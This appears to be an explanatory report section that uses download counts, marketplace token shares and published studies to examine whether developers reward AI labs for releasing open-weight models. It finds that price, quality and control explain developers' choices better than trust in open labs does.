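Opinion polls gave little sign that the public trusts a lab more for publishing its weights. Software developers might, since they read licences, compare models closely and may have to rebuild their products when a lab withdraws a model. They also leave better records, because Hugging Face counts model downloads and online marketplaces count how much text each model processes. These records show developers moving quickly to better models, and often paying more for a closed model when a cheaper open-weight one scores as well. They contain little evidence that developers reward a lab for being open.

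### Llama's decline began before Meta closed its newest model

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. They counted downloads and derived models, which people make by training an existing model further and publishing the result.

Llama's share of new derived models peaked at 44% in August 2024, just after Meta released Llama 3.1. Qwen's share had been 1% that January, but developers increasingly built on Qwen instead of Llama after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. A year later, Qwen also passed Llama in total downloads.

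| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by September 2025 | 323.7 million | 325.4 million |
| Total downloads by March 2026 | 476.0 million | 942.1 million |
| Share of new derived models, February 2026 | 11% | 69% |

Meta launched its closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, 20 months after Llama's peak, so the closure can't have started the decline. Even Zuckerberg's warning that Meta would be careful about what it published came 11 months after the peak.

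Llama fell faster on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models from different companies. In January 2025, it processed 37.4% of the tokens that went to open-weight models. By August its recorded share was zero, but OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open-weight models each month, so some developers may still have been using Llama there.

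Better rivals are a more likely cause than doubt about Meta's openness. In December 2024 the best Chinese open-weight model overtook the best American one on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. Meta also released few models after Llama 4. Hugging Face (2026) reported that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, so a lab that stops releasing models soon loses developers' interest.

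Developers who moved from Llama to Qwen switched between two open-weight families with different licences. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* credits Qwen's growth partly to its generally permissive licences, along with frequent releases and a wide choice of sizes. Llama's best-known restriction applied only to very large companies, so it affected few developers.

Llama kept some of its users. Its downloads grew by about 152 million between September 2025 and March 2026, while Qwen's grew by 617 million. Some of that growth may be noise, because Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later months.

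In August 2026 Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares that figure with much smaller ones for its rivals, but Alibaba's total covers every download site, including China's ModelScope, while the rivals' totals cover only Hugging Face. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives figures for Hugging Face alone. People downloaded Qwen models about 2.045 billion times there in 2026, compared with 418 million times for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, so Qwen still had nine times as many downloads as Meta. These totals combine the months before and after Meta released Muse Spark, so it is impossible to tell from them whether Meta's move to a closed model made Llama's decline worse.

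### What does a download measure?

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. Automated requests inflate the counts of small models most. According to theCUBE Research, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software search text, had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That is three-quarters of the total for all Qwen models, although all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is several years old and little known outside the field.

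The models people pay attention to also differ from the ones their software downloads. On Hugging Face, only one model was in the top 25 for both user likes and downloads in 2026.

Small models account for much of Qwen's lead. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, compared with 32.8 million for all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

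Download counts can also miss heavy use. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was processing 27.2% of the open-weight tokens that Lambert and Brand counted on OpenRouter, without a matching rise in downloads.

Lambert and Brand argue that downloads are still a useful measure because other measures show the same trends. The trends do match for countries, since Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads, derived models and OpenRouter use. They match less well for individual labs. Qwen led in downloads in January 2026, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi led on OpenRouter.

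A derived model is better evidence of interest than a download because somebody had to make it. But the count depends heavily on the definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or over 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Its August count of just over 150,000 was 4.7 times Llama's, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Most of these models probably have few users, since about 86% of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads.

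### OpenAI's success with open weights

Developers don't seem to choose models by how open the maker is. OpenAI keeps its best models closed, yet developers quickly adopted gpt-oss. By spring 2026, a handful of OpenAI models had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's published models combined.

Small models get far more downloads than large ones, so Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size group at the same age. After 180 days, the larger gpt-oss model had 20.3 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its group. DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer downloads than the tenth-placed model in its group throughout, although DeepSeek publishes the weights of its best models.

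Developers used OpenAI's open-weight models even though its flagship models were closed. OpenAI's fame and weak competition among models of similar size probably helped. Some American companies may also have wanted an alternative to Chinese models.

### How developers respond to price and quality

OpenRouter's figures come closer to measuring real use, because they count the text that models process. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined these figures with prices and an index of test scores. They also studied companies that used models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

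Sending text to an open-weight model costs about 87% less than sending it to a closed model with the same test score. Competition keeps the price down, because any company with enough chips can host the published weights, and some models have more than 20 hosts.

Open-weight models' share of the text processed rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues link the rise to more capable open-weight models from labs such as DeepSeek, and the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1. This suggests that developers choose by quality and switch when something better appears. But labs released many models during the year and prices changed too, so this wasn't a controlled test.

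Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of price by comparing what different hosts charged for the same model from day to day. When a host cut its price by 10%, its use rose by slightly more than 10%. This shows that developers look for the cheapest host once they have chosen a model, but the comparison doesn't measure how many would leave a closed model for a cheaper open-weight one.

Needs also vary by task. Programmers chose the most capable models on average, while people translating text used much weaker ones. A developer may therefore use an open-weight model for translation and a closed one for programming without having any general view of openness.

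### Why don't more developers choose the cheaper model?

Nagle and Yue (2025) asked in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* why developers didn't use open-weight models more. They studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when it handled just under 1% of the market for paid access to language models. On average, open-weight models processed 21% of the tokens there but earned only 4% of the revenue.

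The difference comes from the price. Suppose developers buy 100 million tokens, with 79 million from closed models at $1 per million and 21 million from open-weight models at 16 cents per million. They would spend $79 on the closed models and $3.36 on the open-weight ones, which is about 4% of the total.

Nagle and Yue's 21% is hard to reconcile with the peak of 45% that Demirer and colleagues found, since both teams used OpenRouter data from overlapping periods. They may have classified some models or treated free use differently. Both found that closed models processed most of the text.

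Quality did not explain the preference for closed models. The open-weight models people used scored about 90% as well as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. Some open-weight models scored higher than closed ones and cost less. Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Developers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

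To separate openness from price and quality, Nagle and Yue fitted this equation to data on between 82 and 264 models from July 2025:

log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × (test scores) + c × (open or closed) + error

The value of c shows how use differs between open-weight and closed models with the same price and test scores. It ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1. Because the equation uses logarithms, an open-weight model's use equals e^c times that of a similar closed model, so these values mean open-weight models had 63% to 88% less use. When the effect of openness could vary with test scores, c was still negative but no longer statistically significant.

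The equation can't show that developers avoid open-weight models because they are open. Demirer and colleagues counted 75 makers of open-weight models and 10 makers of closed ones on OpenRouter by December 2025. Many of the 75 are little known, so part of the gap between open and closed models may reflect developers' preference for famous labs.

Nagle and Yue also simulated what would happen if everyone using a closed model switched whenever an open-weight one was both better and cheaper. Average prices would fall by about 70%, which they estimate would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. That figure assumes that OpenRouter's small share of the market resembles the rest and that test scores capture what customers need. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, but he and Yue openly acknowledge these limits.

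They suggest about ten possible reasons why developers stay with closed models but can't tell which matter most. Several have nothing to do with trust. Tests may miss qualities such as reliability, rewriting a product's instructions for a new model takes work, and some developers don't notice new releases.

Other reasons on Nagle and Yue's list concern trust, and these favour closed labs. A company may want a large supplier that it can hold legally responsible if something goes wrong. Managers may also think nobody will blame them for choosing OpenAI. Some organisations told Nagle and Yue they feared that an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept questions to a Chinese model even when it ran on the organisation's own computers. Both fears rest on misunderstandings of how downloaded weights work.

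Habit also seems to matter in the Azure data. Even in mid-2025, about half of companies used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several sent more than 90% of their work to one. Xu and colleagues' theory predicts this loyalty, because a team's experience with a model makes it cheaper to keep using it. But most of the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's, so these companies had less choice than OpenRouter's customers.

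### What investors expect from open models

Investors also react to open and closed releases, but they consider different questions than developers do. Björkegren compared 23 open-weight releases with 24 closed ones, from labs including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, and tracked the yields on long-term American government bonds from 15 trading days before each announcement to 15 days after. A bond's yield is the return an investor gets by buying it at the current price.

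Corporate bond yields, like government bond yields, fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. These movements cancelled out, so AI releases as a whole had almost no effect. Some releases came so close together that their 30-day periods overlapped, so Björkegren also used a method that separates their effects and allows for the general trend in yields. The difference between open and closed releases remained, but in some tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the trend.

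Björkegren checked whether something other than openness explained the pattern. A model's quality made no meaningful difference. Among open releases, it also made no meaningful difference whether the lab was Chinese.

Even if open releases did move bond yields, the change would not measure trust in the lab. An investor might sell bonds after an open release because free models could speed up economic growth and raise interest rates, yet consider the lab dishonest and never use its model. A programmer might trust the lab completely and have no opinion about interest rates. Bond yields also combine the views of everyone who trades them, most of whom don't build software with AI.

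### Trust, control or price?

A translation agency that runs Qwen on its own computers might trust Alibaba because the company publishes its weights. It might instead want to avoid trusting any lab, and feel safe holding a copy that nobody can withdraw. Or it might just want to save money. The download would look the same in each case, but the agency would react differently to later events.

| Why the agency uses Qwen | A closed lab offers an equally good model for less | Alibaba stops publishing weights |
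|---|---|---|
| It trusts Alibaba for being open | It stays with Qwen | It loses its reason for trusting Alibaba and may leave |
| It wants to depend on no lab | It stays with Qwen | It keeps its copy and looks for a newer open-weight model elsewhere |
| It wants to save money | It switches | It stays for as long as Qwen is cheapest |

Companies often cite cost as a reason for choosing a model. In November 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen consider the trend a security risk, so they had no reason to exaggerate the models' appeal. Customers also switch between closed labs over price. Replit, which makes software for building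 apps with AI, reportedly moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI because of a discount. But if price were all that mattered, open-weight models would process far more than a quarter of the text on OpenRouter.

Customisation is partly about control, since a company that holds a model's weights can change the model without asking its maker. Holding the weights also protects the company from losing access, as Anthropic's customers did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) applies this argument to governments, which can keep using a model they hold whatever its maker's policy or finances. The paper is a polemic against the closed labs and doesn't measure how many governments think this way, but some are acting on a similar concern. South Korea, for example, has chosen five organisations to build competitive models at home, according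 to Hugging Face.

Many users of open-weight models, including OpenRouter's customers, rent access from a host instead of holding the weights themselves. They depend less on the lab but have to trust the host, which could raise its prices or shut down. They have some protection because they can switch to another host that offers the same model, and Nagle and Yue found 16 that offered DeepSeek-V3. In an article from MIT Sloan, Nagle compared these hosts to Red Hat, which sells support for the free Linux operating system. Customers pay the host to take responsibility for security and for keeping the service running.

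**Trust in an open lab** is the motive with the least evidence behind it. Llama lost its lead while Meta was still publishing its best models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss succeeded although OpenAI withheld its best models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the growth of open models to lower costs, narrowing performance gaps and a desire for more control. It doesn't list trust in the labs, although an organisation that promotes open source would have good reason to mention it.

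American companies' use of Chinese models also suggests that developers can judge a model separately from its maker. In Morning Consult's polls, as many Americans distrusted DeepSeek as trusted it. A company that distrusts DeepSeek can still run its weights on the company's own machines, where the lab can't see the company's data. But it would have to trust that DeepSeek hasn't hidden harmful behaviour in the model.

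A survey could separate the three motives by asking developers whether they would keep using an open-weight model if a closed one cost the same, and whether they would still want it if another company had published it. A sudden change in a lab's policy could also help separate them, but recent cases are poor tests because Llama was already losing users when Meta launched Muse Spark, and Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max continued its existing practice.
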